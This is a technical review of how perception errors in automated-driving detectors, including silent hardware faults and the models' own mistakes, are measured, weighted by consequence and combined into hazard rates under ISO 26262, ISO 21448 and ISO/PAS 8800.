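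They tested a YOLOv5 detector on street images and excluded two groups of conditions in which it was unreliable. In the remaining conditions, the rate of hazardous misses was about 23% per frame, including an allowance for sampling error. If frames were independent, the probability of 14 misses in a row would be

0.23185¹⁴ ≈ 1.3 × 10⁻⁹

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (Zhang, Chong and Youcef-Toumi, 2023) uses the same formula, (1 − recall)ᵐ for m frames, for a robot arm working beside a person. In the driving example, a car travelling at 40 km/h meets a stopped car every 500 metres, or 80 an hour. The crash rate is about 10⁻⁷ per hour, the border between SIL 2 and SIL 3, even though the detector misses the stopped car in nearly one frame in four.

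In their safety case, Salvi and colleagues assume the opposite, that every miss causes a crash. They multiply the miss rate by 2.2 × 10⁻³ stopped cars per frame and get 5.1 × 10⁻⁴ crashes per frame, or about 18 an hour. The two estimates differ by a factor of more than 100 million, and the difference depends on how misses cluster. In the next table, the overall miss rate stays at 23% and only the probability that one miss follows another changes.

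| Probability of a miss after a miss | Probability of 14 misses in a row | Crashes per hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 23% (independent frames) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 50% | 2.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.002 |
| 90% | 5.9% | 4.7 |
| 100% | 23% | 18 |

A miss rate measured on individual images can't show which row applies. A persistent blind spot, such as a type of trailer the network never learned to recognise, belongs in the last row for that trailer. So does a permanent fault that makes the detector miss the car, because the fault remains from frame to frame. In the video experiment by Qutub and colleagues, stuck bits produced ghosts that passed the 10-of-15-frame persistence test and, occasionally, lasting gaps in detection.

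How much an engineer can rely on tracking therefore depends on how long a fault lasts. Suppose a chip has 64 FIT of silent corruption, half from brief activation faults and half from lasting weight faults. An activation fault can add only one miss, so a crash would also require 13 ordinary misses around it. Tracking might remove almost all of the 32 FIT from activation faults, but it gives no comparable protection against the 32 FIT from weight faults.

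A runtime monitor could warn the car when the detector is likely to fail. Salvi and colleagues built one that predicts failures from conditions such as weather, time of day and image contrast, but it caught none of the hazardous misses in their test. They attribute the small gain to the exclusion of the worst conditions beforehand. A neural network used as a monitor caught about 85% of the hazardous misses, but it raised false alarms in 77% of images, which would make the function almost unusable.

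### Speed lost, braking demanded and steering

A count of misses and ghosts treats a parked car 50 metres away like one directly ahead. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, instead estimate how hard a car would have to brake or steer because of each error. For an object at constant speed, the required deceleration is

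a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t))

Here Δv is the closing speed, R is the distance and t is the reaction time, which Kaul and colleagues set at 0.3 seconds. A car approaching a stationary object at 15 m/s has to brake at 3.2 m/s² from 40 metres and at 7.3 m/s² from 20 metres. From 15 metres it would need more than 10 m/s², the limit they assume for emergency braking.

They use this deceleration differently for the two kinds of error:

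- Maximum Deceleration Rate (MDR) is the highest deceleration required at any time while the detector misses a real object. The full calculation also allows the object to accelerate or brake.
- False Speed Reduction (FSR) is the average deceleration that a ghost demands, multiplied by the time the ghost lasts. Two seconds at 3.2 m/s² give 6.4 m/s.

A third metric, Lateral Evasion Acceleration (LEA), measures the steering needed to avoid a predicted collision:

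LEA = 2 × Δy / T²

Δy is the sideways distance the car has to gain and T is the time left after the reaction. Two cars, each 1.8 metres wide, need 2.3 metres between their centres, including a half-metre safety margin. If they are exactly in line, the car needs a sideways acceleration of 1.15 m/s² with two seconds left and 4.6 m/s² with one.

Kaul and colleagues applied the metrics to three detection and tracking pipelines on recorded drives from the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 datasets. They report that 65% to 93% of errors fell below their thresholds. Depending on the pipeline, dataset and object type (car or truck), 19% to 32% of missed objects required braking of at least 4 m/s². Only 0.3% to 13% of ghosts reached the critical level, an FSR of 2.5 m/s.

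The metrics can also change which pipeline looks best. On nuScenes, CenterPoint produced more ghost cars than AB3DMOT (40,172 against 36,239), but its total speed loss was a third lower because the ghosts were shorter-lived or required gentler braking. BEVFusion, which combines lidar and cameras, had a total speed loss about an eighth of CenterPoint's, but its missed cars required more braking in total than those of either lidar-only pipeline.

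A ghost that requires only mild braking can still produce a high FSR if it lasts long enough. One ghost stayed more than 20 metres ahead of a car for 19 seconds and never required braking harder than 1.6 m/s², but its FSR reached 7.2 m/s, nearly the car's speed of about 8 m/s. FSR does not predict how much speed a car would actually lose, though. The worst ghost in the study scored 200 m/s (720 km/h) because the recorded car never slowed down and the metric kept adding required braking.

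The share of critical errors depends even more on which objects count as possible collisions. The main method includes any object the car could reach within five seconds, under generous assumptions about how both might move, and ignores lanes and road boundaries. About 90% of the missed cars on nuScenes that demanded critical braking were not in the vehicle's path. A stricter test that follows one predicted movement reduced the number of critical misses of cars and trucks from 2,946 to 47, or from 23% of all misses to 0.4%. This test can overlook collisions caused by a change of course, so the realistic number probably lies between the two.

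Even the basic labels depend on a convention. Kaul and colleagues count an object as missed if its detected position is more than two metres off, although a planner might handle an error of 2.1 metres well. They recommend using the metrics to find cases that deserve closer study.

### One safety score for objects and lanes

A car can detect every vehicle correctly and still steer into oncoming traffic if it misjudges its lane. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, therefore combine object and lane detection in one score from 0 to 1. Each object gets a weight:

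weight = criticality × severity

Criticality depends mainly on the time until a collision or near miss. It is close to 1 at one second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and close to 0 at four seconds. Severity comes from accident statistics and takes into account speed and, for pedestrians, age. The object score is

S_obj = 1 − (16w₀ + 4w₁ + w₂ + …) / (16c₀ + 4c₁ + c₂ + …)

The w values are weights and the c values are criticalities. The factors of 16 and 4 should make the worst misses dominate. The paper describes sorting the weights in increasing order, which would give the factor of 16 to the least dangerous object, so the intended order is presumably decreasing.

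Suppose a detector finds two of three vehicles, so its recall is 67% whichever one it misses. Suppose also that the vehicles have criticalities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and that only missed objects have a weight above zero. If the detector misses the most critical vehicle, with a severity of 0.8, the score is about 0.3. If it misses the least critical one, with the same severity, the score is above 0.7.

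The lane score depends on how far ahead the car detects its lane, how far the detected lane is from the true one, and how fast a collision with oncoming traffic would be. A formula then combines the two scores so that the worse one has more influence:

S = 1 − (((1 − S_obj)⁵ + (1 − S_lane)⁵) / 2)^(1/5)

Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 give a result of 0.39, whereas a plain average would be 0.6. A final step lowers the score if a missed object lies within a wrongly detected lane, and raises it slightly if correct lane detection keeps the car away from the object.

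Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 scenarios from the DeepAccident dataset, each of which ends in a collision. The mean F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.974 for object detection, but the mean safety score was 0.552. In one scenario the detector missed a car approaching from the left. The object score fell from 0.74 to 0.04 as the cars converged, while F1 stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

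These figures come from statistical models of a lidar and a lane detector. They show how the metric responds to errors, but not how safe any existing detector is. The choice of accident scenarios also makes dangerous misses more common than in normal driving.

The paper gives a pedestrian a criticality of 1 within a zone of five or six metres at normal walking speed, but gives no value outside it. If that value were zero, failing to detect a pedestrian 20 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h wouldn't affect the score, although the car would reach her in 1.4 seconds.

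*A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier metric that is harsher in one respect, because a single missed object can reduce the score to zero however well the system detects everything else. The metric multiplies the score by a factor for each missed object that comes within a calculated safety distance. The factor is 0.9 if a collision would have almost no effect and 0 if it would probably kill someone.

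### Injecting errors into a driving system

Consequence-weighted metrics estimate how the car would have to respond to an error, while system-level fault injection runs the driving software with the error and records what the car does. In *Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Tian, Ding and colleagues (2025) did this with Apollo, Baidu's automated driving software, which fuses camera and lidar data. They simulated 16 types of camera fault and eight types of lidar fault, each in 100 scenarios.

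A scenario counted only if the car drove through it without a violation when there was no fault. Violations included collisions, blocking other traffic, speeding, running a red light and failing to reach the destination. The table gives the average number of scenarios with violations for comparable faults.

| Fault | In the camera | In the lidar |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sensor points in the wrong direction | 0.6 | 95.0 |
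| Sensor has shifted position | 0.6 | 90.6 |
| Noise from faulty internal electronics | 33.3 | 51.0 |
| Strong light | 28.1 | 65.7 |

Apollo's sensor fusion almost completely masked a misaligned camera, because Apollo relies on the lidar for positions. Fusion gave little protection when the lidar itself supplied wrong positions, so a second sensor is not necessarily a full backup for the first.

The numbers come from a search algorithm that adjusted the strength and other details of each fault to provoke violations, so they are not natural failure rates. The search found more violations than random settings did. An average of 33.3 means the search found harmful versions of the fault in about a third of the scenarios.

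Tian and colleagues also tried to reproduce some of the violations with a real vehicle, using cardboard boxes in place of other road users. On average, 60% to 92% occurred again, depending on the fault. They tested only violations from simulation, so the test couldn't reveal dangerous cases that had not appeared there.

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2026) bypass the sensors and change the information that perception sends to the controller. They call these false perceptions hallucinations. In 18,356 simulations, an automated car had to find a gap in traffic at an intersection without signals. The published odds imply approximately the following collision rates.

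| Injected error | Odds of a collision, relative to no injection | Runs with a collision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1.3% |
| One crossing car missing | 5.2 | 6.3% |
| Blind region on the left | 4.9 | 6.0% |
| Positions rotated | 2.5 | 3.2% |
| Ghost car | 2.2 | 2.8% |
| Information delayed by 0.3 or 0.6 seconds | 1.8 | 2.3% |
| Distances wrong by a fixed proportion | 1.5 (not statistically significant) | 1.9% |

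Failing to detect a car was more dangerous than detecting one that wasn't there, as one would expect at a crossing. Across all error types, the odds of a collision tripled and the average minimum distance to another vehicle fell from 8.6 to 7.0 metres.

The low collision rates make the system look more tolerant of errors than it was. Half of the test conditions used permanent errors, and for these the software decided once, at the start of each run, whether the error would occur. The probability that it would ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged 18%, so about 41% of all runs labelled as injected contained no error. If those runs had the normal collision rate, the missing-car error caused a collision in about 10% of the runs in which it occurred.

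Nascimento and colleagues also describe two earlier frameworks, AVFI and Kayotee, which simulate sensor failures and disturb the inputs of neural networks to study the effect on driving. Such frameworks often work only with particular sensors or software, which makes it hard to compare vehicles. Injecting errors between perception and control avoids that problem, but the errors must be realistic. A single ghost car is a much milder error than the dozens of ghosts that a flipped weight bit produced in YOLOv3. To estimate the effect of hardware faults, a team could flip bits in the detector, record its output, and feed the recordings to the controller.

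### Does the rest of the car mask most errors?

Most of the missed objects in the recorded drives demanded little braking, and most simulated crossings ended safely despite an injected error. The rest of the car plausibly keeps nearly all perception errors from becoming dangerous, but when errors are frequent, the few that remain can still be far too many. In the roughly 50 minutes of driving in the nuScenes validation set, the three pipelines had 47 critical misses between them, or about 16 each, even with the stricter collision test. Few of these would necessarily cause a crash, but the failure-rate targets allow less than one dangerous failure in millions of hours.

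Speed also changes how much masking is possible. Suppose a detector can recognise a stopped car from 60 metres, works at ten frames per second and misses the car in 23% of frames. If the approaching car brakes at 8 m/s² and we ignore the reaction time, the detector has 34 frames to find the obstacle in time at 50 km/h, but only four at 100 km/h. If misses are independent between frames, it would miss the obstacle in all four about once in 350 encounters. A tracker that needs several detections before it accepts an object would fail more often. A masking rate measured in city traffic is therefore a poor guide to the rate on a motorway.

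Simulations have similar limits. In the intersection study, the car collided in 1.3% of crossings without any injected error, far too often for a real vehicle. The car's simplified controller may also respond to errors quite differently from a production system. All other vehicles were on the crossing street, so a ghost couldn't cause a rear-end collision.

Recorded drives can't show such chains of events either, because the recorded car doesn't respond to the detector under test. In a closed-loop test, the car's response changes what happens next. If the car brakes for a ghost, its view changes and the ghost may disappear, or the car may stop where another driver doesn't expect it. Kaul and colleagues state that their metrics don't replace closed-loop tests. The metrics can help choose which of the many thousands of errors to test first.

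## Combining hardware faults and model errors in one safety case

Failing to detect a pedestrian is equally dangerous whether a flipped bit or a gap in the training data caused the failure, but the standards cover these causes in separate documents and measure them differently.

### How the standards divide the causes

For road vehicles, ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, meaning random hardware faults and systematic faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, either from foreseeable misuse or from functional insufficiencies. These insufficiencies can be in performance, such as a camera that works poorly in glare, or in the specification, such as one that doesn't account for tractors on the road.

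A third document, ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, followed in December 2024. Its scope includes output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements in the vehicle. It focuses on machine learning, and ISO already lists it for revision.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers both hardware faults and model errors, but it leaves much of the hardware side to ISO 26262. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025) lists among its requirements that developers must fulfil ISO 26262 to argue that random hardware faults and conventional systematic faults pose no unreasonable risk. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg et al., 2025) describes the same division by component. The trained model and the AI system around it fall under ISO/PAS 8800, while ISO 26262 applies to the complete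 vehicle function and all conventional parts, including any conventional pre-processing step inside the AI system.

| Cause of a missed pedestrian | Main document |
| --- | --- |
| A particle flips a bit in the memory that holds the weights | ISO 26262 |
| The resizing code swaps height and width | ISO 26262 |
| The camera can't cope with low sun | ISO 21448 |
| The network never learned to recognise half-hidden people | ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 |

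Outside road vehicles, the closest equivalent is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report that builds on IEC 61508. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that supervise AI, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. It has a subclause on evaluating vulnerability to random hardware failures and refers readers to ISO 21448 for performance limitations. It also notes that some functional safety standards explicitly forbid AI.

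Its successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is still in development. BSI, the British standards body, describes it as joint work by the committees for AI and for functional safety. It will have three parts:

- Part 1 contains requirements. According to DIN, the German standards body, developers are meant to use it together with the applicable functional safety standards.
- Part 2 contains guidance.
- Part 3 contains examples of application.

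The comment period on the committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026 (stage 30.60). The latest dated entries for Parts 1 and 2 show both as newly registered projects on 6 May 2024 (stage 20.00), and both have probably advanced since.

### Three worked examples

Hawkins wrote the use case for BSI to show how a developer can apply ISO/PAS 8800 to a road-sign detector. The analysis starts with the number of stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles, converts this into a probability of missing any one sign, and then derives requirements for the network:

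- It must detect a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of frames within 80 metres.
- It must avoid reporting a stop sign where there is none, with a figure of 99% per frame.
- It must locate signs to within 1.2 metres.

The use case covers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that developers address random hardware failures elsewhere, which is reasonable for a teaching example. But a limit on missed signs applies whatever the cause, so part of it must be set aside for misses caused by hardware faults, and the example doesn't do this.

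A per-frame requirement also can't reveal a rare, lasting fault. Suppose silent faults occur at 64 FIT and each makes the network miss every stop sign for an hour. Averaged over all driving, this adds 6.4 × 10⁻⁸ to the share of missed frames, which is negligible next to the 5% allowed. Yet the affected car could drive through every stop sign during that hour. A safety case therefore has to combine hardware faults and model errors as hazards per hour, not as wrong frames.

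Skoglund and colleagues come closer to treating hardware faults and model errors together. Their example is a neural network that estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If the estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can then overheat or release gas into the passenger compartment. They treat the network as a sensor and use the failure modes that ISO 26262 lists for sensors: values out of range, offset, stuck or oscillating. A stuck value is equally dangerous whether a broken circuit or a badly trained network produced it, so one list can cover both causes.

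A simple conventional monitor checks voltage and temperature and can block the network's output. Skoglund and colleagues point out that the monitor must catch every failure mode, or safety still depends partly on the network. They tested the network by disturbing its sensor inputs, not by flipping bits in the hardware, so they provide no SDC probability. The design is harder to apply to pedestrian detection, where no measurement as simple as a battery's temperature can show that the network has missed someone.

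*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers wrongly ignore components without an ASIL. Its example is a function that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on motorways. The car mistakes a nearby road for the motorway and offers the function, the driver accepts, and the car leaves its lane.

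The ISO 26262 analysis rates this as S2, E2 and C2, which sum to 6, so the function gets no ASIL and ordinary quality management suffices. Under ISO 21448, as Abbaspour and colleagues apply it, any severity and controllability above zero require an assessment of the remaining risk, however rare the situation. The difference makes sense because a random hardware fault would have to coincide with the rare stretch of road, whereas a weakness in the model can cause the same mistake every time a car drives there.

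Abbaspour and colleagues show that the lack of an ASIL is no reason to skip the ISO 21448 analysis. They assume that the remaining risk in their example exceeds the acceptable limit, so the example doesn't show that the function is dangerous.

ISO 21448 and ISO 26262 can lead to very different targets. ISO 21448 lets developers derive a limit from principles such as being at least as safe as a competent human driver. The paper's sample limit is one undesired event per million kilometres, which at 100 km/h is 10⁻⁴ per hour, or 100,000 FIT. ISO 26262's ASIL D target for hardware is 10 FIT. The numbers aren't directly comparable, since an undesired event may be much milder than the violation of an ASIL D safety goal. Adding the two risks requires first defining one hazard for both.

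### Adding the two risks

For a single hazard, such as driving towards an undetected pedestrian, the combined rate is

hazard rate = R_SDC × h_SDC + R_model × h_model

R_SDC is the rate of silent corruptions that remain after protection, and R_model is the rate of the model's own errors. Each h is the probability that the corresponding type of event leads to the hazard. Both rates count events, so missing the same pedestrian in 30 consecutive frames counts as one event.

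In an example with assumed figures, one in ten silent corruptions leads to the hazard, compared with one in 1,000 model errors, because corruption may last longer and affect more objects.

| Case | Hardware faults | Model errors | Combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protected chip, one model error per 1,000 hours | 20 FIT × 10% = 2 FIT | 10⁶ FIT × 0.1% = 1,000 FIT | 1,002 FIT |
| Unprotected chip, same model | 64 FIT × 10% = 6.4 FIT | 1,000 FIT | 1,006.4 FIT |
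| Protected chip, 1,000 times fewer model errors | 2 FIT | 1 FIT | 3 FIT |

With the weaker model, protecting the chip lowers the combined rate by less than half a percent, whereas hardware faults cause two thirds of the risk with the better model. Protection therefore matters most when the model is already very good or other safeguards catch most of its errors.

Researchers have measured parts of each term, but rarely on the same system:

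- **R_SDC:** There are published measurements of raw fault rates, SDC probabilities and coverage. Multiplying them is risky if they come from different chips and fault models.
- **h_SDC:** The evidence is indirect. One example is the stuck weight bits that put lasting ghosts in YOLOv3's video output.
- **R_model:** Test sets give errors per image or per object. To convert them into events per hour, an engineer also needs to know how often the car meets such objects and how errors cluster over time.
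- **h_model:** Simulations and braking metrics give estimates that depend strongly on the scenarios and thresholds.

The recorded drives analysed by Kaul and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the last two. Even under the stricter collision test, each detection pipeline had about 19 critical misses an hour. Keeping the resulting hazards below 10 FIT would require that fewer than one in about two billion of these misses lead to a hazard. That fraction is too small to demonstrate with a driving simulator alone. These were research pipelines, so a production system may do much better.

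None of the three worked examples mentions a requirement to calculate this sum. The ISO 26262 hardware target counts only random hardware failures, and ISO 21448 has its own acceptance criteria. ISO/PAS 8800 has a subclause on the role of quantitative targets and qualitative arguments, according to ISO's published contents list, but the requirements Hawkins lists don't include a combined rate. TR 5469 describes methods and sets no such target. Pai's fault tree for the aircraft sign detector is a precedent in research.

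### Are mistakes from faults worse than the model's own?

Laskar, Rahman and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Deep Learning Neural Network Failures*, compared a trained network's own mistakes with those caused by bit flips. They expected the network to confuse similar things, such as a bus and a taxi, and bit flips to cause stranger errors, such as classifying a bus as an albatross.

The test used two public image sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-100, with their classes sorted into two groups. Group A contains classes that matter for driving, divided into subgroups such as people, large animals and four-wheeled vehicles. Group B contains classes such as household objects and small animals. A mistake counts as safety-critical if the model assigns an object from group A to group B or to the wrong subgroup of A. Mistaking a flower for a boy does not count, because it would only make the car overcautious.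 This definition leaves out the danger of unnecessary braking.

Researchers tested 25 classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-100. In each trial, they flipped one random bit in the output of a random layer. They ran 3,000 trials per classifier on images it had classified correctly and 3,000 on images it had got wrong. On average, 26% of the answers changed by a fault were safety-critical on ImageNet and 37% on CIFAR-100. These shares were 4.1 and 2.3 times as high as among the mistakes the classifiers made without a fault.

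The ImageNet result fits their explanation. About 30% of the sampled images came from group A, so if faults replaced answers with random classes, at most about 30% of the changes would be safety-critical. The observed 26% is close to this limit. The figures for individual networks are much less certain. For example, MobileNetV2's answer changed in only 19 of the 3,000 runs on correctly classified images.

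A follow-up paper, *Investigating the impact of transient hardware faults* (Rahman, Laskar and Li, 2024), repeated the ImageNet comparison with three ways of grouping the classes. Between 5% and 10% of the models' own mistakes were safety-critical, compared with 5% to 43% of the changes caused by faults. The average difference therefore doesn't depend on one particular grouping. But the ranges overlap, so faults may not produce the worse mistakes in every network.

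This comparison applies only when a fault has occurred and has changed the answer, and the answer changed in only 1% to 4% of runs. The published averages make it possible to remove the second condition.

| | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Images the model gets wrong without a fault | 25% | 24% |
| Safety-critical share of these mistakes | 6.3% | 16% |
| Safety-critical mistakes per image, without a fault | 1.6% | 3.9% |
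| Runs in which an injected fault changes the answer | 1.9% | 1.3% |
| Safety-critical share of these changes | 26% | 37% |
| Safety-critical changes per image, with a fault | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The results show that a wrong answer is more likely to be serious when a fault causes it. However, the model's own mistakes would still cause three to eight times as many safety-critical errors as faults would, even if a fault struck during every image.

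The gap widens once the fault rate is included. With 3,200 FIT of raw faults, as in the earlier memory example, a change rate of 0.5% gives about 16 FIT of safety-critical errors. A classifier that processes ten images per second, with safety-critical mistakes on 1.6% of them, makes 576 such mistakes an hour. Even if each harmful fault caused every image in a whole hour to be misclassified, the model's own errors would still account for about a million times as many misclassified images.

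Not all of those 576 mistakes would be hazardous in a real car, and ImageNet has few street scenes. The experiment also excluded weight faults, which last longer. Laskar and colleagues conclude that networks in safety-critical systems likely need protection from hardware faults. This may well be right for a system with a strict failure-rate target, but the comparison alone can't establish it because it doesn't account for how often faults occur.

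### Where a plain sum goes wrong

Adding the risk from hardware faults to the risk from model errors can underestimate the total if faults and difficult scenes interact. Suppose a detector reports objects with a confidence of at least 0.5, and a fault lowers pedestrians' scores by 0.05. The detector still reports a pedestrian whose score was 0.95 before the fault, but misses one whose score was 0.52 because she was half hidden.

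Faults may be most likely to change the output in the most dangerous scenes, as in this example with assumed figures.

| Scene | Share of driving | SDC probability | Chance that an SDC leads to a hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 90% | 1% | 1% |
| Difficult | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| Average over driving | | 1.4% | 2.9% |

Multiplying the two averages gives a hazard probability of 0.04% per fault. Calculating the probability for each kind of scene separately and adding the results gives 0.11%, almost three times as much. The formula remains correct if a team measures h_SDC on scenes in which corruption occurred, but not if it uses typical scenes.

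The evidence for this interaction is mixed. In the ImageNet data of Laskar and colleagues, faults changed 1.9% of initially correct answers and 1.8% of initially wrong ones. Faults might be expected to change wrong answers more often, because models often have low confidence in them. However, Laskar and colleagues didn't measure confidence, and a network can be wrong with high confidence. Random flips in 32-bit numbers also tend to cause either tiny or enormous errors, so the model's confidence may make little difference.

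This effect could matter more on hardware that limits the size of errors, such as the 8-bit accelerator on which faults changed more of LeNet's answers when the network was less accurate. A team could test the effect directly by sorting images by confidence before injecting faults.

A different interaction arises when a backup normally catches the model's errors. An unnoticed failure of the backup is then a latent fault, and the model's next mistake can cause the hazard. If unnoticed backup failures occur at a rate λ and a test finds them every T hours, the extra hazard rate is approximately

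R_model × λ × T / 2

With one model error per 1,000 hours, a backup failure rate of 100 FIT and a test every 1,000 hours, this gives 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or 50 FIT. In the electric steering example, the corresponding term for two hardware faults was only 0.0024 FIT, because both faults were rare. Here model errors are common, so an unnoticed fault in the backup soon becomes dangerous. A calculation that includes only hardware faults would leave out this contribution. Testing the backup every ten hours would reduce the rate to 0.5 FIT.

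Hardware faults and model errors can also share a trigger. Heat, for example, might add noise to the camera image and make a marginal circuit fail at the same time. Retraining the network also changes which bit flips alter its output, so a manufacturer can't simply add a fault-injection result for the old version to an error rate for the new one.
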